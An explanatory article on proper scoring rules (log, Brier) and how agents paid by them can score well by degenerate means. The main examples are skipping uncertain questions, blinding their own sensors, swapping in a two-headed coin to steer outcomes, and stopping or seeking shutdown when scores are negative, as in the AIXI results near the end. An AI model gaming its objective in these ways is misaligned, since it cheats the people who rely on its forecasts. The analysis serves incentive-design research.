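# Degenerate strategies for agents that maximise proper scoring rules such as the log score

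## Scoring rules and the agents that are paid by them

A scoring rule is a function S(p, x) that assigns a number to a probability forecast p once the outcome x is known. Weather services and forecasting tournaments grade forecasts with such rules, and they mostly prefer proper ones, under which a forecaster maximises its expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. This guarantee concerns only what the forecaster reports, so an agent that can also act, and wants only a high score, has other ways to get one. It can look for questions with obvious answers, make its surroundings monotonous, push events towards what it has predicted or, in some set-ups, shut itself down. These are degenerate strategies, meaning ways to score highly that defeat the purpose of the score.

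Proper scoring rules were first developed to prevent a milder kind of gaming. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters graded on an arbitrary scale end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out what the scale rewards is often easier than predicting the weather. He proposed a quadratic penalty on probability forecasts, and I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea back at least to Good. In 1971, Leonard Savage used the rules as a foundation for subjective probability, the view that a probability is a person's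 degree of belief.

### Why honesty pays

It is easy to write down a reasonable-looking scoring rule that rewards lying. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a friend, Skylar, who thinks tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and whose score is the probability she gave to whatever weather arrives. If she reports her beliefs, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, but she can raise it to 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun.

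S(p, q) is the score a forecaster expects from reporting p when the outcome follows the distribution q. A scoring rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no false report has a higher expected score than the true one. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q, so that every false report has a lower expected score. The distinction matters because a rule that scores every report zero is also proper, but gives forecasters no reason to choose a true report over a false one.

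Two strictly proper rules turn up far more than any others. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

S(p, x) = ln p(x)

For discrete outcomes its best value is 0, which a forecaster gets by putting 100% on the right answer, and it has no lower bound. The quadratic or Brier score, for a yes/no event, is

S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the reported probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It runs from 0 to 1. (Brier's own version was a penalty from 0 to 2; halving it and subtracting the result from 1 gives this form. Waghmare and Ziegel note that most recent papers also treat scores as penalties, with lower being better. Gneiting and Raftery treat them as rewards, which is the natural choice when the subject is an agent that maximises something.)

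The table compares the scores that a forecaster expects from several reports when it believes an event has a 70% chance. The last column shows the rule that tempted Skylar.

| Reported probability | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.76 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 99% | −1.39 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
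| 100% | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An agent that believes the event is 70% likely has an expected log score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61 if it reports 70%, and 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.76 if it reports 90%. The 90% report scores a little better if the event happens (−0.11 against −0.36) but much worse if it doesn't (−2.30 against −1.20), so its expected score is lower. Under both proper rules, the expected score is highest for the honest report, whereas the scores in the third column keep rising until the report reaches 100%.

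As the bottom row shows, a forecaster who reports certainty and is wrong scores negative infinity under the log score but 0, the minimum, under the Brier score. The log score also depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Neyman notes that it is the only proper rule with this property, up to scaling and adding a constant.

### Two parts of the expected log score

The log score with its sign reversed, −ln p(x), is the surprisal: a measure of how improbable the forecast had made the outcome. An event given 90% has a surprisal of 0.11 when it happens, and an event given 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. Entropy is the surprisal an honest forecaster expects:

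H(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x)

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has entropy 0.69, a 90/10 event 0.33, and a certainty 0. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the expected log score lost by forecasting with p when outcomes follow q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

These two quantities between them make up the whole expected log score. Start from Σ q(x) ln p(x), then add and subtract Σ q(x) ln q(x):

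Σ q(x) ln p(x) = Σ q(x) ln q(x) − Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The expected log score equals minus the entropy minus the KL divergence. For the forecaster in the table, the honest report has an expected score of −0.611, which is minus the entropy alone. Exaggerating to 90% adds a KL divergence of 0.154, which lowers the expected score to −0.765.

Strict propriety follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(x) / q(x) gives −KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)] ≤ Σ q(x) [p(x) / q(x) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. So KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q.

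The expected Brier score splits in the same way. For a yes/no event it is 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², where q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is and (p − q)² is the penalty for reporting p instead of q. For every strictly proper rule, the expected score is the expected score of an honest report, G(q) = S(q, q), minus a loss for misreporting. For the log score, G(q) is minus the entropy of q.

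Only the loss term depends on the report, while G(q) depends on how hard the question is to predict. A forecaster who honestly reports the true probability for fair coin tosses still averages a log score of −0.69. Statisticians have long treated this as a nuisance when they compare forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, since otherwise a difference in scores may reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the forecasters' skill.

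Brier's own example shows how much a penalty can depend on the local climate rather than the forecaster's skill. He printed ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, with an average penalty of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could have done no better than 0.42, by saying 30% every time. In a town where it rains one day in twenty, a forecaster who knows only that frequency and says 5% every day would average 0.095 by Brier's formula, half the skilled forecaster's penalty.

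Atmospheric scientists partly correct for differences in forecasting difficulty by using skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. The reference forecast is typically drawn from the local historical record. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This is because the divisor varies with how the events turn out. For the Brier skill score, at least, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

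### What propriety takes for granted

Every step above held q, the chance of rain, fixed while the forecaster's report p varied. Propriety rests on this assumption, which was so obviously true in weather forecasting that hardly anybody needed to state it. Brier wanted a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought this standard difficult and perhaps impossible to meet in general, but argued that a scheme for scoring probability forecasts could meet it. That was a fair claim for the staff of the Weather Bureau, who could not change the rain to improve their scores.

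Neyman states in passing the assumption that the expert has no control over which outcome occurs, and uses it to explain why a proper scoring rule stays proper when an arbitrary function f(x) of the outcome is added to it. Waghmare and Ziegel likewise class two scoring rules as equivalent if they differ only by such a term and a positive multiple.

This equivalence holds exactly for a pure forecaster, who cannot affect the outcome. Suppose f pays a bonus of 10 whenever it rains. The bonus does not depend on the forecaster's report, so the best report is still the honest one. But under the same contract, someone with an aircraft and silver iodide for seeding clouds has an incentive to make it rain. Even a constant f can change behaviour if the agent can influence how many times it collects the bonus.

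Removing the bonus does not solve the problem, because G(q) remains. G(q) varies with q, as the entropy does, so anyone who can change q can gain by making G(q) larger.

### Forecasters that act

An agent, in decision theory, is anything that chooses actions so as to maximise the expected value of some quantity, its utility. Let that utility be a proper score. Write q_a for the distribution the outcome will follow if the agent takes action a. A forecaster who only reports faces the problem

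choose p to maximise S(p, q)

while the agent faces

choose a and p to maximise S(p, q_a)

Whichever action a the agent takes, the scoring rule is still proper, so its best report p is q_a and its expected score is G(q_a). This assumes that the report does not itself affect the outcome. In performative prediction it does, so q also depends on p and honest reporting may not be optimal. When the assumption holds, the agent does best by choosing the action with the highest G(q_a), which under the log score is the action that gives the outcome the least entropy. An agent can therefore follow a degenerate strategy while reporting honestly, by making events predictable and then forecasting them with high confidence.

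Two more features separate such an agent from a person answering a single question. It usually faces many scored steps, so that what it maximises is a total over time, and it may be able to decide when the series ends. Often, too, the outcomes on which it is scored are its own observations, such as the next frame from its camera, and there are cheaper ways to alter a camera's picture than to alter the world. Honesty aside, then, it has these ways to raise its score:

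- It can choose its questions, taking one whose answer is nearly certain over one that is open.
- It can stop, which pays if every further step would cost it something and a step not taken costs nothing.
- It can blind itself, say by covering the camera, so that the next frame is sure to be black.
- It can steer, by bringing about the event on which it has placed a high probability.

AI researchers use the broader term reward hacking for gaining high measured reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the weight of dirt it sucks up could repeatedly empty its bag onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dirt, earning a high reward while the house stays dirty. The weight of dirt collected is a crude proxy for cleanliness, so the obvious remedy is a better measurement. A better measurement is harder to find for a proper scoring rule, because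 the score is already a sound measure of whether the forecaster reported its beliefs.

It is not always clear which actions count as degenerate, because good forecasters also launch balloons, read instruments and run experiments, and a scoring rule that discouraged this would be a poor one. McCarthy's 1956 paper already addressed this problem. McCarthy (1981), summarising the paper in a letter to Martin Shubik, described paying a weatherman so that he would report his actual probabilities and also carry out the experiments his client would have carried out in his place, given what they cost him. The solution to the second part was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business and make a fair side bet with him about the weather. He then runs the right experiments because he bears the consequences of the decisions. A score based only on accuracy gives him no stake in those decisions,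 and rewards him for knowing more about the weather whether or not anyone has a use for the knowledge.

McCarthy's weatherman could change only what he knew. Suppose he could also change the weather, and that he believes rain has a 70% chance, so he expects a log score of −0.61. A perfect instrument that told him in advance whether it would rain would raise his expected score to 0, and so would a cloud-seeding aircraft that guaranteed rain. If the aircraft is cheaper to run than the instrument, an agent that maximises its score net of costs will fly the aircraft.

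## Why certain outcomes score better than uncertain ones

The weatherman gains from making rain certain because the honest expected score, G(q), is higher for certain rain than for likely rain. A designer can't remove this difference by choosing a rule that punishes false reports but gives an honest forecaster the same expected score whatever the odds. A theorem about the shape of G shows that no strictly proper rule can do this.

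### Scores as tangents

Take a yes/no event and draw G as a curve, with the event's probability q running from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. The curve is strictly convex if it bends upwards throughout, so that a straight line joining any two of its points passes above the curve between them. Write G′(p) for its slope at p. The characterisation theorem is that a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when some strictly convex G gives its payments by these formulas:

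S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p) G′(p) if the event happens

S(p, 0) = G(p) − p G′(p) if it doesn't

The two possible scores for a forecast p are heights on the tangent to the curve at p. For a forecast of 70%, the tangent at 0.7 gives the score at its right-hand edge if the event happens, and at its left-hand edge if it doesn't. The Brier score has G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.79 at q = 0.7, with a slope of 0.4. The forecast therefore scores 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.91 if the event happens and 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.51 if it doesn't.

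McCarthy and Savage found the theorem for a finite number of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general version, which also covers continuous quantities such as temperature. Their version assumes that scores are finite, except that a forecaster may score minus infinity for giving zero probability to what happened. Where the curve has a corner, any line that touches it there from below can serve as the tangent. With more than two outcomes, G is a bowl-shaped surface and the tangents are planes, but the argument is the same.

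One direction of the proof takes a line of algebra. A forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q expects

S(p, q) = q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0) = G(p) + (q − p) G′(p)

which is the height at q of the tangent drawn at p. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve everywhere except at the point where it touches. So S(p, q) is less than G(q) unless p = q, and the rule is strictly proper.

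For the other direction, start from a strictly proper rule and show that its G must be strictly convex. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short argument that works for any number of outcomes. Let m be a mixture of two different distributions, q₀ with weight λ and q₁ with weight 1 − λ. Then

G(m) = λ S(m, q₀) + (1 − λ) S(m, q₁) < λ G(q₀) + (1 − λ) G(q₁)

The inequality holds because m is a false report whether outcomes follow q₀ or q₁. So G is strictly convex, meaning that its value at the mixture is lower than the weighted average of its values at q₀ and q₁.

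### No strictly proper rule is indifferent

If G is flat, an honest forecaster expects the same score for a coin toss as for a sunrise. The slope of G is then zero everywhere, so the two formulas give the same score for every report and every outcome. This removes the agent's incentive to prefer predictable questions, but also its incentive to report the truth.

Flattening part of the curve removes the penalty for misreporting within that part. If G is straight between 60% and 80%, every tangent in that stretch is the same line, so someone who believes 70% loses nothing by saying 62%. Gneiting and Raftery describe a more extreme case, the zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster called most likely happens and 0 otherwise. Its G is the larger of q and 1 − q, which forms a V of two straight lines. Someone who believes 70% can report anything from 51% to 100% and still expect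 0.70. An honest forecaster still expects a higher score from a 90% event than from a 70% one, so this rule weakens the incentive to report accurately without removing the reward for certainty.

The designer can also add a term f(x) to the score that depends only on the outcome. This adds a straight line to G, which tilts the curve without changing its curvature. Multiplying all scores by a small number flattens the curve, but it shrinks the penalty for false reports in the same proportion.

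Rearranging the inequality above shows exactly how the reward for certainty and the penalty for false reports are connected:

λ G(q₀) + (1 − λ) G(q₁) − G(m) = λ [G(q₀) − S(m, q₀)] + (1 − λ) [G(q₁) − S(m, q₁)]

The left-hand side is an honest forecaster's average gain from facing q₀ or q₁, and knowing which, instead of the mixture m. Each bracket on the right is the loss from reporting m when the true distribution is different. Under a strictly proper rule these losses are positive, so the gain is positive too.

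Any uncertain situation is a mixture of certainties. A coin with a 70% chance of heads is a mixture of sure heads (weight 0.7) and sure tails (weight 0.3). So G(q) is below the weighted average of its values at the certain outcomes, and therefore below the highest of them. Under any strictly proper rule, an honest agent does best when some particular outcome is certain to happen.

### How much certainty is worth

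The table gives the score an honest forecaster expects for a single toss of a coin, depending on how heavily the coin is loaded.

| Chance of heads | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.91 |
| 99% | −0.056 | 0.990 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Under either rule, replacing a fair coin with one that lands heads 99% of the time gives more than nine-tenths of the possible gain in expected score. The rules differ much more when there are many possible outcomes. With n equally likely outcomes, the expected log score is −ln n, which is −6.9 for a thousand outcomes and −13.8 for a million. Each doubling of the number of outcomes lowers the expected log score by another 0.693, so it has no lower bound.

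An agent that honestly forecasts n equally likely outcomes expects a Brier score of ½ + 1/(2n), scaled to match the table. This is 0.5005 for a thousand outcomes and never falls below 0.5. Cutting a million possibilities down to a thousand would therefore gain the agent 6.9 under the log score but only about 0.0005 under the Brier score. The Brier score seems much safer only when one forecast covers the whole situation. If the agent forecasts a thousand fair coins separately and adds up its Brier scores, it expects 750 out of a possible 1,000, so it can again gain a great deal by simplifying the situation.

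### Free evidence

An honest forecaster welcomes evidence because of the same convexity. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has a 70% chance and can check a barometer without penalty. The reading is equally likely to be low, which would raise the estimate to 90%, or high, which would lower it to 50%. The two possible estimates average 70%, as they must if the forecaster is consistent.

Without looking at the barometer, the forecaster expects a log score of −0.611. After looking, it expects either −0.325 or −0.693 with equal probability, an average of −0.509. The reading may well leave the forecaster less confident, but looking raises its score by 0.102 on average. By the identity above, this gain equals the average loss from reading the barometer and still forecasting 70%.

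Pruss (2026), in *More on strong open-mindedness*, calls a scoring rule "open-minded" if it never requires a person to refuse free information, and notes that every proper rule has this property. This assumes that gathering the evidence carries no penalty, that the forecaster updates correctly, and that looking changes neither the event nor the list of things to forecast. If the forecaster must also predict the barometer reading and is log-scored on that prediction, looking adds a 50/50 question with an expected score of −0.693, while improving the expected score on the original question by 0.102. An agent whose score depends on everything it observes may therefore do better by leaving the barometer covered.

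The guarantee also averages over the forecaster's own uncertainty, so it may not hold from the perspective of a bystander who already knows the answer. Suppose a proposition is true, and a colleague who gives it 90% is about to see evidence that will move her to either 100% or 80%. Because the proposition is true, she has a five in nine chance of moving to 100%. Her Brier score is 0.990 if she sees nothing and 0.982 on average if she sees the evidence, so a bystander who wants her Brier score to be high would hide it. Her log score improves with the evidence, from −0.105 to an average of −0.099. Pruss finds that the log score never gives a bystander such a reason to hide evidence, while the Brier score sometimes does. He cautions that he hasn't written down some of the proofs behind his list of results, but the calculation here matches his results for these two rules. In this respect, the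 log score is better than the Brier score for an agent that controls what others learn.

### The sensor and the two-headed coin

Now the agent has some power over the event it must forecast, the toss of a fair coin. Its utility is its log score minus whatever it spends. If it does nothing, it reports 50% and expects a score of −0.693.

The agent could buy a sensor that reveals how the coin has landed before the report is due. It would then report that side with certainty and score 0, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Or it could swap the coin for one with two heads and report heads with certainty, which also scores 0.

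As with the weatherman's instrument and aircraft, the agent buys whichever is cheaper, but the choice matters to the person who wanted the forecast. The sensor gives the agent information about a toss that is still fair. The two-headed coin makes every toss land heads, which would cheat anyone relying on the toss to settle a dispute impartially.

At any given level of confidence, an agent's expected log score is the same whether it learns about the coin or simplifies it by loading it, even when some uncertainty remains. A sensor that is right nine times in ten leaves the agent 90% sure of one side or the other, with an expected score of −0.325. A coin loaded to land heads nine times in ten gives the same expected score.

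### Rules that favour one outcome

The two purchases tie because the log score treats heads and tails alike, as does the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery point out that it is easy to make an asymmetric rule by taking a strictly convex function G that changes when the outcomes are swapped and deriving the scores from its tangents. They cite Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately, which is a practical reason to consider asymmetric ones.

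If G(p) = p², where p is the probability of heads, the tangent formulas give S(p, 1) = 2p − p² for heads and S(p, 0) = −p² for tails. This is the Brier score with 1 subtracted whenever the coin lands tails. Like the bonus for rain in the previous section, the deduction leaves the rule strictly proper but gives the agent a reason to prefer one outcome.

| What the agent does | Log score | Brier score | Rule with G = p² |
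|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts a fair coin | −0.693 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Uses a perfect sensor | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Swaps in a two-headed coin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swaps in a two-tailed coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, a certain tail scores 0, while a fair coin has an expected score of 0.25, so an agent maximising this score would prefer a fair coin to a two-tailed one. Proper scores reward being near an outcome with a high G rather than certainty as such, and under an asymmetric rule, being certain of a different outcome may be the worst situation of all. The same asymmetry matters when an agent can choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. The sensor still raises the expected score from the unaided forecast's 0.25 to 0.50, because the curve is still convex.

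No proper scoring rule can make even a perfect sensor worth more than the best available swap. With a perfect sensor, the agent expects the average of the scores for certain heads and certain tails, weighted by how often each comes up. With a free choice of coin, it gets the higher of the two scores, and an average can't exceed the highest number in it. The two options are worth the same under a symmetric rule, and the swap is worth more if the rule favours either outcome. A designer who changes only the rule can therefore achieve at most a tie, in which case the agent will choose whichever option takes fewer resources.

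Symmetric rules have their lowest G at 50%. In a September 2025 post, Pruss wondered whether this might explain why people enjoy being confident, even about bad news, since their expected accuracy is higher the closer their belief is to 0 or 1, but he ended up doubting this explanation.

### Skipping hard questions

People on public forecasting sites can seldom change the world events they forecast, but they can choose which questions to answer, and this is enough to produce a mild version of the same behaviour. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines the incentives on three such sites, Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus.

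Suppose a site ranks people by their average Brier loss, (p − y)², which is 1 minus the Brier score used above, so lower is better. A forecaster has answered ten questions with an average loss of 0.10. The next question is about an event that she correctly believes has a 70% chance of happening. Her expected loss from an honest answer is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she answers, her expected average rises to 0.11, and if she skips the question, it stays at 0.10.

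Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who wants a low average Brier loss should skip every question whose probability q makes q(1 − q) greater than her current average, even if she knows q exactly. If her average is 0.10, she should skip every question with a probability between about 11% and 89%. A forecast of 60% would raise that average whatever happens, because its loss is 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting tournaments, advises forecasters to choose questions where effort will improve their forecasts, which can be sensible. But the people who run a platform also need forecasts on the uncertain questions, and a ranking by average Brier loss places a forecaster higher if she skips them.

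Some sites score forecasters against a reference predictor by subtracting the crowd's loss from the forecaster's. If the site then averages these relative scores, forecasters have an incentive to skip different questions, such as those the crowd already has nearly right. If the crowd gives 5% to an event that a forecaster knows won't happen, answering 0% improves on the crowd's score by a few thousandths at most. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters usually beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so a good forecaster would lower her average by answering this question.

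Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them, as CSET-Foretell did in 2021, removes that problem, since any expected improvement on the crowd raises the total. But it also lets forecasters collect points by copying the crowd. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a newcomer who knows nothing about the subject enters their average, 40%. If the event happens, the two lose 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the newcomer loses 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they lose 0.20 on average and the newcomer loses 0.16. The newcomer is 0.04 ahead in both cases. Because the Brier loss is a convex function of the forecast, copying the crowd's average beats the average member of the crowd whenever its members disagree, and leaving the question blank earns nothing. Metaculus's points system also favoured answering many questions. One of the two authors, who was among the site's top 50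 forecasters, judged that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median.

The forecasts in all these cases may be honest, but Sempere and Lawsen also found a fault on Good Judgment Open that rewarded dishonest ones. The site averaged a forecaster's loss over the days a question was actually open, so the early days counted for more if the question closed early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the next two weeks and can't happen after that, but the question stays open for the rest of the year unless the event happens. If it happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, and if it doesn't, they make up 2/52 of it. A forecaster who says p for those two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a loss of 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p², which is lowest at p = 74%. The rule becomes proper if each day's weight is based on how long the question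 was scheduled to be open. The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the fault and that its separate platform for professional forecasters used a proper rule.

To discourage skipping, Sempere and Lawsen suggest either requiring everyone to answer every question or filling in the community median for any blank and averaging over the full list. Under the second method, if the median on the 70% question is 50%, a forecaster who skips it has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for answering honestly, so she answers. This method has the drawback of giving no special reward to whoever forecasts first. But it penalises people for leaving a bad median uncorrected, and nobody has to copy the median by hand to avoid falling behind.

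This remedy works because it fixes the list of questions, so forecasters cannot skip uncertain events. It would not stop the agent with the coin, which can answer every question and still swap the coin before the toss.

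## Why a running total of log scores can reward stopping

A fixed list of questions prevents skipping only if the forecaster has to finish the list. An agent that makes one forecast after another may be able to end the series early by switching itself off or getting itself destroyed. Whether stopping early raises its total score depends on the zero point, which is the score the agent gets for a step on which it makes no forecast, including every step after it has stopped. A programmer who adds up an agent's scores until it stops has set the zero point at 0, perhaps without noticing.

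Under the log score for discrete outcomes, 0 is also the best score there is. Suppose an agent faces 100 tosses of a fair coin and forecasts each one honestly. It expects −0.693 from each toss, so it expects −69.3 by continuing and 0 by stopping before the first toss. An easier series doesn't change the answer. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the agent expects −32.5 from 100 tosses, which is still worse than 0. Over T steps, an honest agent expects a total of

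−(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T)

where H₁ is the entropy of the first outcome and each later H is the entropy the agent expects to face at that step, given what it will have seen by then. No term can be positive, so no plan of any length beats stopping. A plan ties with stopping only if the agent is certain of everything it will see.

The log scores of successive forecasts add up to the log of the probability that the agent gave to the whole sequence. Any particular sequence of 100 fair tosses has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, whose natural log is −69.3. The empty sequence, which contains no forecasts, has a probability of 1, whose log is 0. An agent that maximises its total log score therefore favours histories it considers probable, and each further uncertain event makes a history less probable.

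Under the Brier score written as 1 − (p − y)², the same agent expects a total of 75 from forecasting 100 fair coin tosses, so it continues. Under the penalty version, −(p − y)², it expects −25 and stops, although the two versions differ only by a constant of 1 per forecast.

### Paying for each step

One possible fix is to add a constant c to the score at each step, so that a forecast scores c + ln p(x). The rule stays strictly proper, and an honest agent expects to score c minus the entropy of its forecast. If its situation never changes, it continues when that entropy is below c and stops when it is above c.

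| What the agent forecasts at each step | Expected surprisal | Expected score, c = 0 | Expected score, c = 1 | Expected score, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank screen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A fair coin | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| A fair die | 1.79 | −1.79 | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| A card from a full pack | 3.95 | −3.95 | −2.95 | −1.95 |

When a constant c = 1 is added to the log score at each step, the agent will forecast coin flips for as long as it is allowed to, but it will stop if it can only forecast die rolls. With c = 2, it will forecast die rolls but will still stop rather than forecast card draws. With c = 2, the agent also prefers long runs in predictable environments. Forecasting 100 die rolls is worth 20.8 to it, while forecasting a blank screen for 11 steps is worth 22.

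When the situation changes, the agent has to compare whole plans. Suppose c = 1 and the agent must forecast three rolls of a die before three steps of blank screen. The rolls lower its total by 2.38 and the blank steps raise it by 3, so it continues through the rolls to reach the blank steps. If the blank steps come first, it gains the 3 and stops before the rolls.

Adding a bonus of c to the log score at each step has the same effect as giving each missed step a score of −c instead of 0. If the agent could have run for M steps but stops after T, its bonuses total cT = cM − c(M − T), and it cannot affect the constant cM. A one-off penalty for stopping is different because it doesn't grow with the number of steps missed.

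The designer can set c = ln n, where n is the number of possible outcomes at each step. Entropy can't exceed ln n, so an honest agent then never expects to lose by continuing. Its score measures how much it improves on a predictor that gives every outcome the same probability. But this choice can make c large. A picture of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so c would be 69.3. An agent watching a blank wall would score the full 69.3 per step, and one watching a scene with ten pixels that change at random would still score 62.4. Almost all of the agent's score then comes from staying in operation, which gives it at least as strong an incentive to survive as to predict well.

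### Averages and discounts

Dividing the total by the number of steps gives ten fair tosses and a thousand fair tosses the same score, −0.693, but the agent can still gain by stopping early. Like a forecaster who skips hard questions on a public site, it avoids steps that would lower its average. It stops before a fair toss if it has averaged −0.10 so far, but continues if it has averaged −2. Adding a constant c to each step's score raises every average by c, so it doesn't change when the agent stops. The designer still has to choose a score for an agent that never starts, since it has no average.

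The agent can also raise its expected average score by stopping after a good result. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time, so that honest forecasts average −0.325 in the long run. The agent forecasts one toss and stops if it lands heads, with a score of −0.105. If it lands tails, the agent scores −2.303 and keeps forecasting until that first score hardly affects its average, which rises to about −0.325. Its expected average is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−0.325) = −0.127, so it cuts its expected loss by more than half without forecasting any better.

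Under this plan the agent also gains by exaggerating. It dilutes its first score whenever the coin lands tails, so an overconfident first forecast barely lowers its average. Reporting 99% on the first toss raises its expected average to −0.042, and moving closer to 100% can raise it further. The log score is proper for each toss, but the average is not, because the first forecast counts for more when it succeeds than when it fails. Good Judgment Open's scoring fault, which gave the early days more weight when a question closed early, worked in the same way.

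Discounting multiplies the score of each successive step by a further factor γ, slightly less than 1, which makes an endless total finite. With γ = 0.99, a fair coin tossed forever scores −0.693 / (1 − 0.99), or −69.3. The agent still prefers to stop and score 0, because shrinking a negative number doesn't make it positive. Discounting can change the agent's choice when some scores are positive and others negative. With c = 1, three rolls of the die followed by three blank steps total 0.62 without discounting. With γ = 0.9 the total falls to −0.17, because the rolls come first and are discounted less, so the agent stops before reaching the easier steps.

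### Metres and centimetres

A continuous quantity such as a distance can take any value in a range, so each exact value has probability zero. Forecasters therefore score predictions of these quantities with the log of a probability density, which is probability per unit of measurement. A density can be greater than 1, so its log can be positive.

For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) forecast with a standard deviation of σ, an honest forecaster expects

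−ln σ − ½ ln(2πe) = −ln σ − 1.419

Suppose two agents have the same instruments and make the same forecasts of an object's position, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, but one works in metres and the other in centimetres. The first has σ = 0.1 and expects a log score of +0.88 per step, or +88 over 100 steps. The second has σ = 10 and expects −3.72 per step, or −372 over 100 steps. To maximise its total, the first agent runs for as long as it can, while the second stops at once.

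Switching from metres to centimetres subtracts ln 100 = 4.605 from every score. Statisticians can ignore this, because halving the spread of an accurate forecast gains ln 2 = 0.693 in either unit, and the gap between two forecasters' scores stays the same. But an agent that can stop compares its score with zero, so the unit affects when it stops. It continues while its spread is below 24 centimetres if the unit is metres, but only while it is below 2.4 millimetres if the unit is centimetres. The zero point for a continuous quantity is therefore arbitrary, because it depends on the unit chosen.

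Digital sensors round their readings, so outcomes are discrete again and scores are never positive. The same agent expects about −3.72 per step if its sensor rounds to the nearest centimetre and about −6.02 if it rounds to the nearest millimetre, so a finer sensor gives it a stronger reason to stop.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reached the same reversal from a more general starting point. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The probabilities AIXI gives to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers never produce another observation and no general method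 can identify them all.

Martin and colleagues propose interpreting the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the only possible observations are light and darkness, and the agent gives them probabilities of 50% and 30%, then the missing 20% is the probability it gives to never observing anything again. An agent chooses each action based on its latest observation, so without a new one it can't act either.

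An agent of this kind provably behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Its expected reward is a sum over possible observations, weighted by their probabilities, and missing probability adds nothing to the sum. The agent therefore treats death as worth 0 even though its designer never specified a reward for it.

Two further theorems apply to an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some alternative has a value above 0. If rewards are bounded and always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, which turns a range of 0 to 1 into a range of −1 to 0, can therefore turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. This happens because the agent loses 1 only for the steps it lives through,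 so it loses less by dying sooner. If it always lived forever, every possible future would lose the same amount and the shift would not affect its choices.

The second theorem applies to scores that are negative and bounded. Log scores do not quite fit, because they equal 0 when the agent is certain of the outcome that occurs, and they have no lower bound. If an agent gives every possible outcome a probability between, say, 0.1% and 99.9%, its scores are negative and bounded, so the theorem applies directly.

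The results change when the agent has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Suppose AIXI is weighing two hypotheses that differ only in that one carries a 10% chance of death at each step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so after 50 steps they have fallen to about 0.5% of their original value, whichever hypothesis is true. The agent can never observe its own death, the event that would correct it. But it becomes confident only about risks it has taken. If it always avoids a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe. The effect would be reversed for an agent with negative rewards, since each failed attempt to die would be evidence that the method doesn't work.

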